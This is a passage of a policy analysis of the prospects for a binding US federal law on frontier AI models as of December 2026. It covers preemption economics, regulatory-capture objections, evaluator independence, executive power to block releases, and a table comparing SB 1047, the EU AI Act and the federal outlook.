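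**Economic stakes.** The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a law that covers five or six companies. Opponents' case doesn't depend on the exact number, though, because a law that delayed frontier models would also delay the revenue and discoveries that come from them, and nobody has a good estimate of their value either.

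**Distrust of the companies asking for rules.** Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argues that very large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers most of this objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and Sacks's objection would apply to a law covering such models.

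In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since taken two such steps, its 14-day wait and its six-week delay in pre-training, though a sceptic could find both too small to be convincing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's proposals from the other direction. He thinks Amodei is sincere but wants the industry to regulate itself, and that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. One of them would place outside evaluators inside each company. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that evaluators with the same skills, working in the same building for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for them. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, he objects, the money comes from the companies they are supposed to check. He compares this to Arthur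 Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose severe fines.

Amodei concedes the last point in his November essay, where he asks for a law and says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. The SAFE AI Act would go further by using government evaluators. Neither change would solve the problem of pay, because the government is the employer least able to match $400,000.

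Many legislators share the distrust. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, told Curi that it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans than the AI industry. Anthropic added to the distrust in October, when its draft bill included the preemption it had broadly opposed. But some people who distrust the companies still want Congress to regulate them. The ARI letter argues that the government must set the standards because the companies have broken the public's trust.

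**Executive power.** A law that lets officials block a model gives that power to whoever holds office. In 2026 that was the administration that had switched off Anthropic's best model by private letter. Democrats who voted for such a law would be trusting officials they accuse of favouritism, and Republicans would be creating a power that a Democratic president might inherit in 2029. The Senate negotiators' answer was to let companies challenge a decision in federal court. Supporters say a statute could also limit the discretion officials already use.

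Bullock has the opposite worry, that officials might not use the power at all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety, and Bullock doubts that Lutnick would make it a priority. Bullock still favours passing a suitable law, so that the authority exists if officials change their minds.

### What a binding law seems to need

The record since 2024 suggests five conditions. The table applies them to SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the prospects for a federal law.

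| Condition | SB 1047 (2024) | EU AI Act (adopted 2024) | US federal law, 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible harm or near miss | No | No | Yes |
| A divided or supportive industry | Divided, mostly opposed | Divided | Divided |
| An agency able to act | No | Small | No |
| A majority that survives a veto | No | Nobody had a veto | No |
| An answer on foreign rivals | No | Partly | No |

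Europe shows that a legislature can act without a disaster to prompt it, but also that political disputes continue after a law passes. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would drop a proposed directive on AI liability. That November, amid complaints that regulation was holding European companies back, it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Enforcement of the duties for the most advanced models still began on schedule. Those duties fall mostly on American companies, which probably made them easier to keep. The EU partly addresses concerns about foreign rivals by applying the same rules to anyone who sells a model in Europe.

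In the United States, near misses have done more to produce powers to stop a model than to produce disclosure laws, which California and New York passed before Mythos. The release approvals of June 2026 are a partial exception to the whole list. Officials alarmed by a near miss held back two companies' models without a new law, a majority or the industry's support, but for less than three weeks.

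Industry is more favourable than it was in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a much weaker bill. But companies can support a slowdown in principle without accepting rules that would enforce one. OpenAI's June blueprint would not let the government block a release, and CCIA and NetChoice still oppose duties much milder than a waiting period.

Money could fix the lack of an agency sooner than it could fix the other conditions. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts more than usual. At $400,000 each, that budget would cover 250 people and leave nothing for computing. Bullock argues that the government can't build such expertise in days or even months, so it has to start before it knows which powers it will need.

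Congress is closer than ever to having the votes for a binding law, but not close to having enough to override a veto. Republicans control both chambers until January. The morning after the election, Hashim projected that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. A binding law therefore almost certainly needs Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the defeat and growing public concern about AI might lead Trump to sign a law that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. Trump has already gone from trying to forbid state AI laws to holding back finished models, so a further change is possible, but he has not promised one.

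A new chip rule and a British proposal for a pact address foreign rivals, but there is no agreement with China. Without one, a law that delayed American companies by a month or two might still pass, but a year's delay would use up their entire lead, even on Amodei's most generous estimate.
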